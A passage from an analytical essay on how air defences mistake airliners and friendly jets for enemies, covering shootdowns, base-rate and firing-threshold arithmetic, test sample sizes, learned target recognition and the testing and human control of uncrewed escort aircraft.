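Ukraine International 752 could have been one of those few even with a perfect feed. The feed would have shown the airliner in its true position, while the misaligned launcher would have shown an aircraft up to 16 km away with no flight plan. A crew might have concluded that there were two aircraft and fired at the unidentified one. A simple check would catch this error. If the launcher shows every airliner off its position in the feed by the same angle, the launcher is misaligned, and software could block it from firing.

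Jamming can cause a similar mismatch. According to Report, preliminary information suggests that the Azerbaijani airliner experienced "technical interference" near Grozny as well as physical damage. The phrase probably refers to jamming of satellite navigation, which the pilots had told controllers they had lost. Forces jam navigation signals to stop drones, so an airliner's broadcast position is least reliable when nearby batteries are searching for targets.

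### Calling on the emergency frequency

The *Vincennes* and the *Sides* sent Iran Air 655 four warnings on the civil emergency frequency. The *Vincennes* also sent warnings on the military emergency frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor. The airliner's crew did not answer any of them. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civil emergency frequency because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two air traffic control centres. Crowe called the failure to monitor it "significantly negligent".

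Fogarty also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. He proposed adding the aircraft's civil transponder code, which the ship could already see and which the pilot knows because he sets it himself. Crist rejected the new wording, saying the revised warning already in use was adequate. Fogarty's version seems clearly better, since it takes a few more seconds and removes most of the doubt about which aircraft is being warned.

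Obeying a warship's orders can also endanger an airliner. On 8 June 1988 the American frigate *Halyburton* challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner. Warships should therefore coordinate such orders with air traffic control where they can, although American ships had a limited number of civil-band radios, which made it hard to listen to both the channel used for challenges and air traffic control.

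A pilot's failure to answer a challenge is weak evidence of hostile intent. In the month before the shootdown, American forces in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, only two of them to commercial aircraft. Their crews had a lot of practice challenging Iranian military pilots but almost none with airliners, so it was hard to know how often an innocent airline pilot would fail to reply.

### Advice since 2020 and the wars of 2025 and 2026

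Canada lost many citizens and residents when Ukraine International 752 was shot down, and it then started Safer Skies, an international effort to improve how governments and airlines share warnings. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, revised its manual on flying over or near conflict zones in 2023. The manual advises governments to assess the danger from air defences in their own airspace, coordinate with their armed forces, and restrict or close routes when necessary. Airlines should make their own assessment instead of assuming that open airspace is safe.

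ICAO cannot close a country's airspace. The state that controls the airspace has to decide, and it is often a party to the conflict. Other governments can forbid their own airlines to enter, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes warnings about particular areas. In January 2025, two weeks after the Azerbaijani crash, EASA advised airlines not to fly over western Russia at any altitude. The advice was sensible but late, and it had little effect on EU carriers because Russia had barred them from its airspace in 2022.

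During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the Indian military accused Pakistan of leaving its airspace open while it launched drones, and of using airliners as a shield. Pakistan closed its airspace on 10 May. If the Indian account is right, Pakistan kept its airspace open during its own attack, roughly as Iran had in 2020, and the airliners were not hit because Indian crews held fire or had no reason to shoot in that direction.

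Governments acted faster in June, when Israel attacked Iran. Israel, Iran, Iraq and Jordan closed their airspace within hours. On 23 June Qatar closed its airspace shortly before Iranian missiles arrived at the American air base there. Iran had signalled that attack in advance, so Qatar had more time than governments usually get.

Air defences do not appear to have shot down any airliners in these conflicts or in the American war with Iran in 2026. This is weak evidence that crews have become better at recognising civil aircraft, because airliners that stay out of the airspace are safe however poor the crews are. The shooting down of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 suggests that crews under attack still cannot reliably recognise aircraft, even those of their allies. For now, the safety of airliners depends mainly on someone closing the airspace before the shooting starts.

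## How the accident risk is calculated and tested

If airliners and friendly fighters stay in the air during an attack, their safety depends on how often the air defences mistake them for enemies. A system that is almost always right can still fire at many of them, because it normally tracks far more harmless aircraft than hostile ones.

### Few attackers among many aircraft

In this made-up example, a battery tracks 1,000 objects in one night, of which 10 are hostile. The software labels 99% of the hostile tracks correctly. Its false-hostile rate, the share of friendly or civilian tracks that it wrongly labels hostile, is 0.5%. On average, it therefore labels 9.9 of the hostile tracks and about 5 of the other 990 tracks as hostile. About a third of its hostile labels are wrong, even though it labels 99.5% of all tracks correctly.

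Now suppose that a mass missile attack makes 500 of the 1,000 tracks hostile. The same software finds 495 of them and mislabels 2.5 of the harmless ones, so only about one hostile label in 200 is wrong. Automatic fire is safer in a mass missile attack than on a quiet night only in the sense that a larger share of the shots is justified. A friendly pilot near the battery runs the same 0.5% risk of a wrong label in both cases. There are fewer wrong labels during the mass attack only because fewer friendly aircraft are flying.

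Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 faced conditions much closer to the quiet night. Brookings quotes the Defense Science Board's figure of a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio", which compares 41,000 sorties with nine missile attacks. It adds that automation would have made more sense under the heavy attacks that planners had expected. If each sortie had produced one track, a false-hostile rate of 0.5% would have labelled about 205 friendly aircraft as hostile, alongside the nine missiles. The crews actually shot down friendly aircraft at about a hundredth of that rate, but two of their 11 engagements were still fratricides.

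Published test scores can hide this effect. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a detector that picks up drones' radio signals. It missed 13 of the 1,776 samples with a drone and raised false alarms on 14 of the 384 without one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of drones found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.9924 out of 1. But 82% of the samples contained a drone. If only one in 100 did, nearly four out of five alarms would be false at the same error rates.

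### What a human check prevents and what it costs

Requiring a person's approval helps most if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. On the quiet night, an operator who independently stops 90% of the false targets cuts them from about 5 to 0.5. The operator might phone the air base or compare the track with data from a different kind of sensor. An operator who looks only at the same faulty track may stop just 20%, which leaves about 4.

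Multiplying the two error rates hides this difference. Suppose the operator misjudges only 1% of friendly tracks in tests. Multiplying this by the software's 0.5% gives an expected rate of one friendly track in 20,000 that both get wrong, or 0.05 tracks in the night. But the operator's 1% amounts to about ten tracks. If four of them are among the five that the software got wrong, the battery fires at four friendly aircraft, 80 times the number expected from multiplying the rates. Such an overlap is plausible because a steep dive or a dead transponder makes a track hard for both to identify. The risk depends on how often the operator is right when the software is wrong, and his overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

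The check also means that the operator will reject some real attackers and approve others too late. This example assumes that the independent check rejects 5% of the correctly labelled attackers and takes too long for another 10%, while a quick look at the screen loses 5% to both errors combined.

| Situation | Wrong shots | Attackers nobody fires at in time |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, automatic fire | 5 | 0.1 |
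| Quiet night, independent check | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Quiet night, look at the same screen | 4 | 0.6 |
| Mass attack, automatic fire | 2.5 | 5 |
| Mass attack, independent check | 0.25 | 79 |
| Mass attack, look at the same screen | 2 | 30 |

On the quiet night, the independent check prevents about 4.5 wrong shots and lets 1.5 more attackers through. That is worthwhile unless an attacker that gets through does more than three times as much harm as a wrong shot. In the mass attack, the check prevents 2.25 wrong shots and lets 74 more attackers through, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong shot does at least 33 times as much harm as an attacker that gets through. Even this calculation is too favourable to the check, because it assumes the operator is late for only 10% of targets, and an operator with 500 targets would be late for far more.

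### The threshold for firing

The same comparison of harms explains the threshold given earlier for a single track, p > F/(A + F). Holding fire costs pA lives on average, the probability that the track is hostile times the deaths from an attack. Firing costs (1 − p)F, the probability that it is not hostile times the deaths from a wrongful shot. Firing therefore costs less if

(1 − p)F < pA

which rearranges to that threshold.

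This derivation assumes that the interceptor always hits. If it hits attackers and airliners equally often, the hit rate cancels out and the threshold stays the same. If it hits 95% of airliners, which cannot dodge, but only 70% of attackers, the threshold rises slightly, from 91% to 93% for an airliner with 200 people on board and an attack that would kill 20.

Written as odds, the rule is to fire if p/(1 − p) > F/A, which makes it easier to see how the number of attackers affects the decision. In the example, the software labels 99% of hostile tracks and 0.5% of harmless ones as hostile, so a hostile label multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 198. On the quiet night the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 2 to 1. In the mass attack they start even and rise to 198 to 1. If the harmless tracks are such airliners, the crew needs odds of at least 10 to 1, so the label is enough reason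 to fire in the mass attack but not on the quiet night. A commander who sets fixed criteria for automatic fire is in effect forecasting how many attackers will come, and the forecast for Iraq in 2003 was badly wrong.

The values of A and F depend on who chooses them. The formula counts every death equally, but a base commander might give more weight to the soldiers he is responsible for. If he gives a passenger's death half the weight of a soldier's, his threshold for the airliner falls from 91% to 83%. In manual mode, an operator chooses the values, and he may think the missile is coming at him, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. In automatic mode, officers and engineers have chosen them beforehand, perhaps without noticing. Nobody in either group represents the passengers, which is a good reason for a government to set a minimum value of F for all its batteries.

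Engineers often avoid deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed target by capping the false-alarm rate and then detecting as many targets as they can. *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026) uses this method to recognise drones by their sound. With the false-alarm rate capped at 1%, its neural network detected 93.8% of the drones and a simpler program detected 72.3%. Choosing the cap still means trading false alarms against missed drones. If only one sound in 100 comes from a drone, about half of the network's alarms at that setting are false. A cap suited to a system that only sounds an alarm could therefore be far too loose for one that fires a gun.

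### How many trials are enough

The rule is useful only if people know the error rates. Suppose testers want to show that a battery's false-hostile rate is below r = 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were exactly r, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error would be (1 − r)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this chance must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

or about 300,000 error-free trials. If the software makes one error along the way, the requirement rises to about 474,000. Smaller tests prove much less. After 1,000 trials without an error, testers can say only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which on the quiet night would still allow three false targets.

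The figure of 300,000 is more than seven times the 41,000 sorties the coalition flew in the invasion of Iraq. Even with only 1 wrong label per 100,000 tracks, there would have been a 34% chance of at least one wrong label over those sorties, assuming one track each.

Making the trials independent is harder than running enough of them, because software can process 300,000 recorded tracks much faster than aircraft can fly them. If 300 flights each supply 1,000 nearly identical tracks, the software may treat all the tracks from one flight alike. The testers would then have about 300 independent trials and could claim only a rate below 1%.

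Shulman measured a related problem in a public set of drone recordings, which contained 1,332 drone files from only 257 recording sessions. When he divided short clips at random between training and testing, pieces of the same recording ended up in both, and the simpler program appeared to find 93.7% of the drones at a 5% false-alarm rate. When he kept each session entirely in either training or testing, it found 87.5%, so it missed about twice as many drones as the first test suggested.

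Testers need fewer trials if they test the software and the operator separately. About 30,000 error-free trials would show, with 95% confidence, that the software's error rate is below 1 in 10,000 friendly tracks. An operator who rejects all of 29 planted false targets has shown, with the same confidence, that he stops more than 90% of such targets. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than one wrong shot per 100,000 friendly tracks, with at least 90% confidence. The rates can be multiplied only if the planted targets resemble the software's real mistakes and the operator does not know that they are coming.

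### When a test result stops being valid

A test result applies to the software version and the mix of tracks that the testers used. A new version can contain new errors, so strictly the count restarts at zero, although testers can run the old recordings through the new version.

A new theatre changes the mix of tracks. Suppose the software's only fault is that it mislabels one in 200 diving fighters with dead transponders. If one test track in 1,000 is such a fighter, the overall error rate is 1 in 200,000 and the software passes. In a war where such fighters make up one track in 20, the same software has an error rate of 1 in 4,000. Testers could reduce this problem by reporting a separate rate for each kind of track, but they would then need 300,000 trials with diving fighters alone to show the same low rate for them.

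*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. It finds that established methods rely on two assumptions: that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, and that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change to the system. The review covers AI agents for military command, which retain information and choose their own sources, so their behaviour can change without a new software version. It excludes rule-based software like Patriot's. But its proposal that test evidence should expire under defined conditions, with someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty, would be sensible for a missile battery too. A move to a new theatre would be an obvious condition for expiry.

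### One fault in every battery

An average error rate does not show whether mistakes come one at a time or all at once. Suppose that each of 60 batteries fires at a friendly aircraft on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, there is a wrong shot about every 17 days, and three or more on the same day about once in 80 years. Now suppose that all 60 run software with the same fault, and on one day in 1,000 a faulty data file or a new kind of jamming triggers it everywhere at once. There are then 60 wrong shots on that day and none on the other 999. The average is the same, but commanders may lose dozens of aircraft before they can order the batteries to stop, whereas if the errors are independent they can investigate one accident before the next.

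Human crews also share training and orders, so their errors are not fully independent. But unlike copies of the same software, crews differ in how tired, experienced or suspicious they are. Most software faults probably fall between fully independent and fully shared errors, because they appear only when an aircraft happens to fly in a particular way near a battery. According to Brookings, Pentagon investigators named Patriot's automated functions as a contributing factor in the Tornado shootdown and two other friendly-fire incidents.

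A shared fault also makes a second battery a poor check on the first, as the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 suggested. When two batteries each mislabel 0.5% of friendly aircraft, both will mislabel the same aircraft one time in 40,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in 200 if they always make the same errors. A radar of a different design would be a better check, as long as its software did not copy the first battery's label.

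One advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a fault can correct it in every battery. For this to work, crews must report what they see and someone must pass the reports on. This did not happen with the false tracks that a battery crew in Jordan noticed before the 2003 invasion. Armed forces could also install new software in a few batteries first, so that a new fault does not reach all of them at once.

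Laboratory tests with one copy of the software can reveal faults that all the batteries share, but finding a fault in one particular battery, such as the misaligned launcher in Tehran, requires checks on each battery in the field.

### Software that learned from examples

In 2003, Patriot's software compared tracks with profiles that people had written. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls such rule-based AI "just software" and considers standard test methods suitable for it. In machine learning, developers instead give a program many examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, sometimes millions or billions of them, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. The guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes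 in the input can change the output.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. The experiments below are therefore evidence about learned target recognition, which future air defences may use, and not about the Patriot software of 2003.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested a neural network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network recognised 96.8% of vehicles in new images from the places where it had trained, but only 22.8% in places it had not seen, partly because it had learned the background. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in both training and test images, a network still named the right type 63.3% of the time in the standard test, where guessing would give 2.5%. In the unfamiliar places, showing the network only the vehicle raised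 its accuracy to 30.8%.

Aircraft in open sky have less background to confuse a network than vehicles on the ground do, but a network could learn a similar shortcut from flight paths. If every friendly aircraft in the training data flew in a corridor, the network might recognise the corridor instead of the aircraft. A damaged fighter that took a shorter way home would then look unfamiliar or hostile.

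Shaya's second result is more worrying for allied aircraft. He trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at a steep radar angle, but on images of ten other types only at an angle 45 degrees shallower. When tested at the steep angle, the network, which could not answer "unknown", recognised 9.0% of the images of those ten types and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30. Yet it recognised 68.6% of the images of the 30 types at that angle, so a user could easily have thought it reliable there. An air defence system could similarly mistake an ally's new fighter for an enemy type if the fighter was missing from its training data.

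Which mistake a classifier makes depends on the labels it can choose from. In *AirGuard*, Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that uses mobile network signals as radar to tell drones from birds. One target was an eight-rotor aircraft of a type built to carry passengers. When the training data included that aircraft, the system correctly classified it as a drone 99.85% of the time. When the system was trained on only two small drones and two kinds of bird, it did so 4.49% of the time and otherwise classified the aircraft as a bird. An air defence battery would not fire at a bird, but software that had to choose between "missile" and "drone" could have made a deadly mistake.

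Some changes in conditions do less damage. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) reports that using a different microphone clearly altered a drone detector's input data but should not affect its performance much in the setting studied.

Designers can also let a system reject targets it does not recognise. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a test under jamming with 12 simulated aircraft types, three of them absent from the network's training data. The network correctly identified 96.29% of the known aircraft. Its score for telling known from unknown types was 90.53%, meaning that in about nine out of ten random pairs of one known and one unknown aircraft, it rated the unknown one as less familiar. This is useful but too weak to be the only basis for a decision to fire.

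An input's unfamiliarity is also an imperfect guide to whether a network will misclassify it. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, including US Navy and Air Force researchers, trained networks on simulated radar images with added noise. They used a separate method to flag images that were unlike the training data. For the four networks they examined closely, the method flagged 48% to 92% of the simulated images without noise, which the networks classified well, but only 16% to 32% of the matching real images, which the networks classified less accurately. A battery that held fire at every unfamiliar track would reject many correct identifications and still act on some wrong ones.

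This undermines the firing threshold, because p is only as reliable as the software's estimate. A network that reports 95% certainty about a type of aircraft missing from its training data would pass a 91% threshold, even if a government had chosen A and F carefully. Shaya suggests a precaution that doesn't require a better network. The system refers an image to an analyst if the training data contain nothing close to the current viewing angle for some type of target. A battery could similarly switch off automatic firing while any type of allied aircraft in the area was missing from its training data. Its crew would need an up-to-date list of those types, which the crew of the *Gettysburg* might have struggled to get.

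### Whether armed forces can run the tests

*Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's operational testers say they lack the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against AI and other new technologies. Their office, DOT&E, has also reported gaps in its ability to test long-range networked weapons on open-air ranges. Those gaps matter because a battery that depends on distant radars and data links can fail in ways that do not show up when testers examine it alone.

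Congress's audit office found in December 2025 that Pentagon test policies did not fully match leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. It made 13 recommendations, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The think tank CNAS (2025) says that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. The drone detector's F1 score is one such measure.

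Armed forces could collect part of the missing evidence during ordinary service. A battery can keep its launchers disabled and record every track it would have fired at in automatic mode. Near an airport with 1,000 flights a day, it would track 300,000 flights in ten months, at almost no risk to anyone. The record would include late departures, storms and failed transponders, but hardly any damaged fighters or wartime jamming. Commanders could therefore rely on it more to estimate the risk to airliners in peacetime than the risk to their own pilots in a war.

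## How uncrewed escorts have been tested and judged

A battery near a busy airport can record hundreds of thousands of flights because the traffic comes to it. Collecting such data will be much harder for an automatic weapon that is itself an aircraft. The US Air Force has ordered two types of collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters under the direction of a pilot or a ground operator. It wants at least 500 by 2032, as Trevithick and Altman report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (2026). Such a jet could escort other aircraft, protecting them from attack.

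### Flying beside the aircraft it protects

A battery endangers a friendly aircraft only when it fires. An escort can also collide with one. If two jets fly side by side and one turns into the other, they meet after roughly

t = √(2d/a)

where d is the gap between them and a is the sideways acceleration. At 30 metres per second squared, about three times gravity and well within a fighter's ability, a gap of 150 m closes in just over 3 seconds and a gap of 500 m in under 6. A supervisor could hardly notice the turn, judge it and send a correction in that time, so software on the escort has to prevent the collision.

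The escort also has to identify aircraft while everything is moving. Planners can draw corridors and engagement zones around a battery the night before, but the directions in which an escort can safely fire change every second. Suppose the data link fails just as the fighter, flying at 250 metres per second, starts a turn like the one above. If the escort's software calculates the fighter's position as if it were still flying straight, the estimate will be wrong by about 60 m after two seconds, 370 m after five and 1.4 km after ten. With an enemy jet a kilometre or two away, the software could then label the enemy as friendly. The escort's own radar can reduce the error, but the type of radar fighters carry covers mostly the area ahead, so it may not detect a fighter flying behind the escort.

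The AIM-120, the American missile used in the CCA tests, adds a further risk because it switches on its own radar near the end of its flight. If a friendly jet is close to the target by then, the missile may home in on that jet instead, much as a Patriot interceptor may have done in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown.

Unlike a battery, an escort can fly up to an unknown aircraft and look at it without risking a pilot, but the delay may endanger the crewed aircraft behind it. The certainty required to fire follows from the earlier threshold, p > F/(A + F). If an attack would kill the one pilot the escort protects, and the unknown aircraft may be a friendly single-seat fighter, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 67% if the attack would succeed only half the time, and to over 99% if the unknown aircraft may be an airliner with 200 people on board. An escort protects fewer lives than a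 battery guarding a base full of soldiers, so it should be more cautious about firing.

Designers must also decide what the escort does when it loses contact. Older aircraft then follow a fixed set of approved actions, according to *A Rulebook for Surprises* by Search (2026), an Air Force test pilot who was the first in his service to operate a CCA. An escort that flies home leaves the fighter without its protection, while one that stays has to keep clear of the fighter without help. An escort that flies home with neither a working link nor a working transponder also poses the same problem for the battery at the base as the returning fighter in the first section, except that nobody on board can answer a radio call.

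### One engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical mission, a crewed fighter flies at 250 metres per second with an escort 15 km ahead of it. The escort's radar detects an unknown aircraft 80 km further ahead, coming towards them at the same speed. The pilot wants to stop it before it gets within 40 km of the fighter, close enough to fire. The escort's missile averages 1,000 metres per second.

The unknown aircraft starts 95 km from the fighter and is 40 km away after 110 seconds. The missile takes about 33 seconds to hit it there, so the pilot has 77 seconds to approve the shot, minus the time the escort needs to get into position. With the same radar and missile but no escort, the pilot would have had 27 seconds. Of the 50 seconds gained, 30 come from detecting the aircraft from further forward and 20 from firing from there.

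The table divides the work as the Air Force's public statements suggest, and fills the gaps with assumptions.

| Step | Who does it | How it could endanger a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Set the area, spacing and limits on firing | Human | The limits may be out of date |
| Hold position ahead of the fighter | Machine | A sudden turn may cause a collision |
| Detect and track the unknown aircraft | Machine | Two tracks may merge |
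| Propose an identification | Machine | A friendly jet may have a dead link or transponder |
| Judge the target and approve the shot | Human | The pilot may trust a wrong label |
| Move into position and choose the moment | Machine | A friendly jet may enter the area after the approval |
| Launch and guide the missile | Machine | The missile may home in on the wrong aircraft |
| Call off the attack | Human | The command may arrive late or not at all |

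The human makes the most important decision but relies on the machine's proposed identification. The machine then acts on that decision at a moment the human may not know in advance.

### Missile shots at targets that did not exist

Both types of CCA have fired an AIM-120. General Atomics' YFQ-42 fired one in November 2026 at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). The manufacturer announced the shot on 30 November in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (General Atomics, 2026) and stressed that the missile came from an internal bay, which helps hide the jet from radar. Anduril's YFQ-44A had already fired an inert AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave in July, as Stassis reported at the time.

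The Air Force prepared for the July shot in stages, according to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026). The YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check how it handled. They then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon, and used a simulated environment to confirm that the aircraft carried out the operator's commands precisely. The aircraft launched a missile only after these tests.

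These shots tested carrying, commanding and releasing a missile well, but they tested identification poorly because a digital target exists only as data. The Air Force has not said whether the scenarios included any friendly aircraft that the system could have mistaken for the target. Even if they did, two launches without a wrongful shot would only establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate of wrongful shots is no higher than 78%. The Air Force had ordered both types into production in June, before either had fired a missile.

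In July the Air Force also took YFQ-44As to an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews loaded inert missiles and practised servicing, refuelling and relaunching the jets. The jets flew alongside crewed aircraft in local airspace and took part in simulated scenarios, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Independent operational testers watched the exercise. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* quotes their commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, as saying that data from such exercises could support fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process".

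This approach saves time and lets testers see how ordinary operators use the aircraft. But the squadron ran the exercise to develop its procedures. Unless someone plants misleading tracks in such an exercise, as in the tests of operators described earlier, testers will learn little from the data about how often a crew approves a shot at a friendly aircraft.

### Emerald Flag

Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida at the start of December 2026 to join Emerald Flag, a large exercise that usually focuses on networks and command links. The journey of about 1,785 miles was unusual because American aviation authorities tightly restrict where uncrewed aircraft may fly. Crewed planes very probably accompanied the four jets. No results were public when Trevithick and Altman reported the flight on 3 December.

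Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the squadron that prepares CCAs for service, said in September that Emerald Flag would be their first real exercise with a large force. The CCAs would join older and newer crewed fighters in an offensive counter-air mission, meaning an attack on an enemy's ability to fight in the air. American doctrine counts fighter escort among such missions, so the exercise may come closer to testing escort than anything before it. Bartlett expected the CCA part to be small. He wanted to learn whether pilots come to trust the aircraft, and to check basics such as whether the radio and the button for designating a target work.

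Boeing's MQ-28, a similar uncrewed jet first developed for Australia, took part in another large exercise, Valiant Shield, earlier in the year. It is not part of the Air Force's CCA programme.

### Software flying with a pilot on board

Some of the best evidence that software can manoeuvre near crewed jets comes from tests with a pilot on board. In 2023, machine-learned software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. The jets came within about 600 m of each other, and the safety pilots on the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights.

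In May and June 2025, software from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen E in three trials of long-range combat. The software manoeuvred the jet and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real fighter.

These trials are better evidence about flying than the missile shots are, because other aircraft were actually present. However, the opponent's identity was never in doubt, and neither jet had to protect a third aircraft. The person on board could also feel the jet move and take the controls at once, whereas a pilot supervising an uncrewed escort has to watch it on a display and correct it over a radio link.

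### Whether the person or the aircraft decides to fire

When the Air Force announced the July shot, it promised that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the tests helped to show that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

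The statements are compatible if the operator selects a particular aircraft as the target. The software can then fly to the right position, choose the moment and launch. Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, this would count as semi-autonomous.

The statements conflict if the "parameters" can be an area and a type of aircraft. A pilot might authorise fire at any fast jet that is inside a zone and does not answer IFF, and the software would then select the target. The pilot would have decided on the weapon release only in the sense that a Phalanx crew authorises every shot by switching on automatic mode.

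The first reading is more likely, because the Air Force called CCAs "semi-autonomous" in the same announcement and emphasised that the YFQ-44A had obeyed its operator's commands. But it has not publicly defined the parameters, so outsiders cannot rule out the second reading.

Even under the first reading, an approval can become outdated. If the escort takes 30 seconds to reach its firing position, a friendly jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 7.5 km in that time. A sensible rule would cancel the approval after a few seconds, or as soon as a new track appears near the target or the missile's path. The pilot could then check again and renew the approval.

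The Air Force also said that the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", but no radio link can guarantee this if an enemy jams it. Cancelling every approved shot when the link fails would protect friendly aircraft best, but it would also let an enemy disarm the escort by jamming. That risk seems acceptable where airliners or many friendly jets are flying, though a commander whose fighters are deep in enemy airspace might disagree. No public information shows which choice the Air Force has made.

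The rule that people make the decision to fire has lasted through several years of development. Air Force officials said much the same when they were still drawing up the CCA programme, according to The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*. But the rule is only a policy, and the 2023 directive would allow software to select targets if senior officials approved. An escort might even be exempt from that review as a form of local defence, if crewed enemy aircraft count as "materiel".

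### How to keep the escort from hitting its own fighter

In the same article, an Air Force general said drones could already keep formation with a crewed fighter. The Marine Corps was less confident in TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*, calling collision avoidance at close quarters a major challenge. Both can be right, because it is fairly easy for a drone to follow a fighter that flies straight but hard to stay clear of one that turns sharply to dodge a missile.

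The CCA programme's shared autonomy software went wrong on a much simpler task during the first flight in which it controlled one of the aircraft. It had to hold a height and speed and stay inside an area on the map, choosing for itself which way to turn. Search, who was supervising, saw it make an inappropriate turn and ordered it onto a preplanned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision. He could step in quickly because he was not also flying a fighter, and a specialist was on call.

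*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) identifies what could go wrong in a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would steer a distant wingman into formation with a crewed leader. Developers would train the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over thousands or millions of simulated attempts. Either the X-62A or a modified Learjet would serve as the wingman, with a safety pilot on board.

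The researchers did not trust the network to avoid collisions, and added a separate program called run time assurance. It checks each command before it reaches the aircraft's controls. If the network wants the command u_des, the program sends the command u that

minimises ‖u_des − u‖² subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i

Here x is the state of the aircraft, including their positions and speeds, and each BCᵢ is a safety condition. One condition might keep the jets apart and another keep the wingman inside the test area. When the network's command meets every condition, the program passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change needed to meet them all.

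A minimum distance alone would be a bad condition, because a wingman can still be outside that distance and already be closing too fast to stop. A simplified version of a better condition is

d − d_min ≥ v²/(2b)

where d is the gap to the leader, d_min the smallest gap allowed, v the closing speed and b the rate at which the wingman can slow down. With a gap of 150 m, a minimum of 50 m and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the wingman may close at up to about 32 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, the program would let it continue.

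If the leader's position data is two seconds old, the true gap is 90 metres, and the limit at that distance is 20 metres per second. The program would then approve a command that takes the wingman closer than the minimum distance, even though its mathematics is correct. Run time assurance can protect the fighter from the network's mistakes, but like the network, it depends on current position data.

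Hobbs and colleagues then used systems theoretic process analysis to examine the commands passing between the ground station, the leader, the wingman and the wingman's components. A command can be unsafe if it is given in the wrong situation, not given when needed, given too early or too late, or kept in force for too long or too short a time. The method identifies possible accidents in which every component works as designed, as well as those that begin with a broken part.

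Their analysis covered flying, but the same method suits weapon release. A pilot could approve a shot with a friendly jet behind the target, or fail to send a cease-fire because he is dodging a missile. The approval could arrive after the target has merged with friendly aircraft, or stay in force after the target has turned away. A rule that requires a human decision directly settles only who gives the command, and leaves its timing and duration to designers.

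Such safety conditions are easier to write for collision than for misidentification, because software can measure distance but not hostility. A program could usefully block any missile whose path passes near a known friendly position. It would not protect a friendly jet whose data link has failed, because the program would not have its position.

The safety pilot remained the last safeguard in the Have Leash plan, and Hobbs and colleagues treated their analysis as only part of what an operational aircraft would need. They cite an estimate that checking an autonomous control system by traditional methods could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. That is a good reason to put the safety conditions in a small, separate program that engineers can check more thoroughly than the network.

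### What pilots do with bad recommendations

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested what happens when a pilot directs several CCAs and their information is wrong. They put 28 people in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for controlling four CCAs. Half were experienced military pilots, averaging about 1,600 flying hours, and the others had little or no flying experience. Each person flew four missions against ground-based air defences.

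Every mission contained five tracks, some real targets and some decoys. The tablet combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score from 0% to 100%, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The researchers secretly made some scores misleading. Participants could check a score by opening the readings from individual CCAs, and after each decision they received a message showing whether they had been right.

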